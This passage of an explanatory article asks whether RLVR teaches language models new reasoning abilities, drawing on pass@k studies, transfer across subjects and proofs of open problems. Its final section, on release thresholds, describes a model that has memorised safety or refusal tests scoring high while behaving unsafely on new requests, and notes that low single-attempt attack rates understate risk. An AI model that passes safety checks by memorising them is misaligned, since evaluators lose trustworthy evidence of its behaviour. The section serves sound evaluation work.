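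But guessing does not seem to explain most of the result. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved in under 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024 the counts were five of six and four of six, samples too small to show much. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

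Contamination is another possible complication. If a Qwen model reaches a sound solution once in 256 attempts before reinforcement learning, it may be reproducing that solution from its pretraining data. But Llama showed the same pattern, so contamination can't be the whole explanation either.

*On the Limits of RLVR* makes a theoretical version of the argument. It proves that RLVR mostly preserves the base model's support, the set of responses that the model has some chance of producing. The intuition is that RLVR can reward only what the model writes. In practice, this limit is loose. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts, so the solution is within its support. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time, though nobody who had sampled the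 original model would have said it already had that ability.

Some experiments find gains at larger *k*. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 90 AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. The trained model beat the untrained one at every *k* up to 32. The untrained model might still catch up at 100 or 200 attempts, which weakens this evidence against Yue and colleagues.

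Yin and colleagues also checked what had improved when the MATH500 score rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. Wrongly formatted answers with correct reasoning fell from 1.8% of responses to 0.6%, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, so better formatting accounts for only about one of the eight points gained. But a model can reason better on average without being able to solve any problem it couldn't solve before.

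The choice of training problems may explain much of the disagreement. *The RL Training Recipe*, a Machine Learning at Scale newsletter, summarises a Carnegie Mellon study in which reinforcement learning added ability only on problems at the edge of what the model could do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its original abilities. The main mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had been trained on GSM8K and MATH, much of which Qwen2.5 could already solve. The Manufactoria run, which went from no successes to nearly 100%, used problems that were far harder for its model. When an ordinary run on standard mathematics problems reports a gain, it is safer to assume that the model has become more reliable than that it has gained new abilities, but this is not a general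 rule about RLVR.

### Why "no new ability" does not mean a lookup table

The pass@k results are evidence about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it teaches answers. Suppose a model carries digits correctly in one attempt out of ten before RLVR and in nine out of ten afterwards. It has gained no new ability in Yue and colleagues' sense, but it is using an algorithm and will do better on sums it has never seen. What a model newly gains can also be just a lookup table entry, as when it stores 834 for a sum it could previously only guess.

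| What RLVR did | pass@1, original problems | pass@256, original problems | pass@1, changed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made a known method more reliable | Rises | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Made a remembered answer more reliable | Rises | Flat or falling | Flat |
| Taught a new method | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Stored a new answer | Rises | Rises | Flat |

Pass@256 helps show whether a method is new to the model, while changed problems help show whether the model is applying a method or recalling answers, so neither test can replace the other. For most users the last column matters more, because a model that reliably applies a method is useful even if it already had that method before training.

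### Transfer to other subjects

A method for solving mathematics problems may not help with law or medicine. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning. The 16 tests covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-intensive reasoning, including law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

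Both averages depend heavily on a few models. Two coding models gained 30 and 25 points in their own subject, and the other 16 showed no gain on average. Three models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their subjects, and the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. Still, 12 of the 18 did worse outside their training subjects, so the general direction is probably right.

The 18 models also differed in their data and training methods. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a controlled study, in which they trained copies of one model on 40,000 problems each from mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning. None of the three copies improved significantly outside its own subject. They then repeated the mathematics run with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and with a Llama model:

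| Starting model and algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | +3.13 points | −1.81 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, DAPO | +3.96 points | −1.27 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | +6.47 points | +1.41 points |

The Llama gain outside mathematics is small but statistically significant, so transfer is not always poor. Training on mathematics also improved programming, and the losses were in knowledge-intensive reasoning.

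These losses are poor evidence that the model stored answers. The main runs used each problem only once, so RLVR had little chance to teach the model its answer. A model can also learn a sound method for algebra that doesn't help it read contracts. Success in another subject is more informative, because memorized mathematics answers wouldn't help a model write a program.

Answer format may distort some of the figures. One finance model's score on PubMedQA, where each answer is yes, no or maybe, fell from 3.26% before training to 1.28% after. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the grading program probably could not parse most of the model's answers in either test.

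Yin and colleagues found much larger transfer to programming. Their mathematics-trained model rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, although its training data contained almost no programming. They started from a base model, while Hu and colleagues started their main runs from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A base model has more to gain from simply learning to answer questions properly. Yin and colleagues' model scored 43.4% on graduate-level science questions both before and after training, which fits the weak transfer to knowledge-intensive subjects.

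Yin and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on ordinary chat requests, using ratings from a second model and no reference answers. That copy reached 79.2% on MATH500 and 82.3% on HumanEval. Gains of this size therefore don't show that RLVR stored answers in the model. Much of the improvement seems to come from abilities that several kinds of training can bring out.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* evaluates more than 20 reasoning models and finds that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other subjects, but that gains from reinforcement learning transferred better than those from supervised fine-tuning. It attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own responses. For agents, *Paying Less Generalization Tax* links better transfer to training environments that give the agent more information to process and require more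 planning.

### Problems with no answer to remember

An open problem is the cleanest test for retrieval, because no solution exists to retrieve. In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. As Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explain, a polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the determinant of an *n* × *n* grid. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

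2^(*C* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for some constant *C*, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs, according to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

A model could have recalled that experts expected VP ≠ VNP, so only the proof counts as evidence. For matrix multiplication, recalling the expected answer would have given the wrong result. The work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n*^ω, and OpenAI's system proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing extreme confidence that it was 2.

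These systems can therefore construct long, correct arguments that nobody had written down. They still use remembered material, as mathematicians do. Aaronson notes that both VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book", but a system can remember a technique like this and also have an algorithm.

The proofs don't show how much RLVR contributed, because there is no matching result from the same systems before RLVR. But they make it hard to defend the reading of the pass@k dispute in which RLVR only brings out what a base model can already do, since the base models behind these systems would then already have been able to do a great deal.

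Published successes are also selected. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, points out that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. With a proof checker, this selection is harmless for mathematics, since one correct proof is enough. But a set of checked proofs is weak evidence of how often the system would be right on a problem chosen by someone else.

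Researchers can measure a model's success rate on unpublished problems with known answers. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 final answers right. That is a success rate of 98%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 89% to nearly 100%. Several correct answers first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The model could not have memorised the answers from publications, though it may have known similar calculations. The problems were well defined and would typically take a world expert a day or less, so the result doesn't show how well the model can choose what to calculate.

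Such tests become contaminated when newer models already know the answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Two models that had not seen the human method achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from invention. Even with that knowledge, they did not fully solve the task.

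This evidence does not validate any particular benchmark score. A system that can prove new theorems may also have memorised MATH500, in which case its score would exaggerate its advantage over a model that had not. The evidence applies even less to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model with a different training history. A developer who wants to claim a gain for one model has to test that model.

### Release decisions and safety thresholds

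Some developers set a capability threshold, a test result above which a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Suppose the threshold is 60% on a 100-question test of a dangerous skill. A model that remembers 20 leaked answers and can solve half of the other 80 questions will score 60%, although it would score about 50% on a test of new questions.

When a test measures a dangerous skill, this error leads to unnecessary caution. It is more harmful when a high score counts in favour of release, as on tests of accurate medical advice or refusal of harmful requests. A model that has memorised such a test may then be released even though it doesn't behave safely on requests that differ from those in the test.

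Discounting a suspicious score too heavily is also risky, because a narrow test can miss real ability. A model that finds a working attack in 2% of its attempts has a reassuringly low pass@1, but someone who can make 100 independent attempts and check each one has an 87% chance of success. Tests of dangerous skills should therefore report pass@k, with *k* set to the number of attempts a determined user could make and check. A developer that releases the weights from both before and after RLVR should test both versions, since the earlier one may have the higher pass@k.

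Format can also hide ability, as it did for the untrained Qwen model in the one-example study. A safety evaluator who overlooked this would underestimate the danger, so it is important to try several prompts and read some failed responses. Light fine-tuning can also show what a model can do once it answers in the expected format.

Testing only the subject used in training is not enough. When Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, its programming score rose by 24 points. A developer who re-tested only mathematics would have missed this large change in a skill that matters for computer security.

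Fresh problems reduce the first error, but a small set gives an imprecise score. With 50 new questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could still be above a 60% threshold. The developer can apply the stronger safeguards anyway or write more questions, though reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400.
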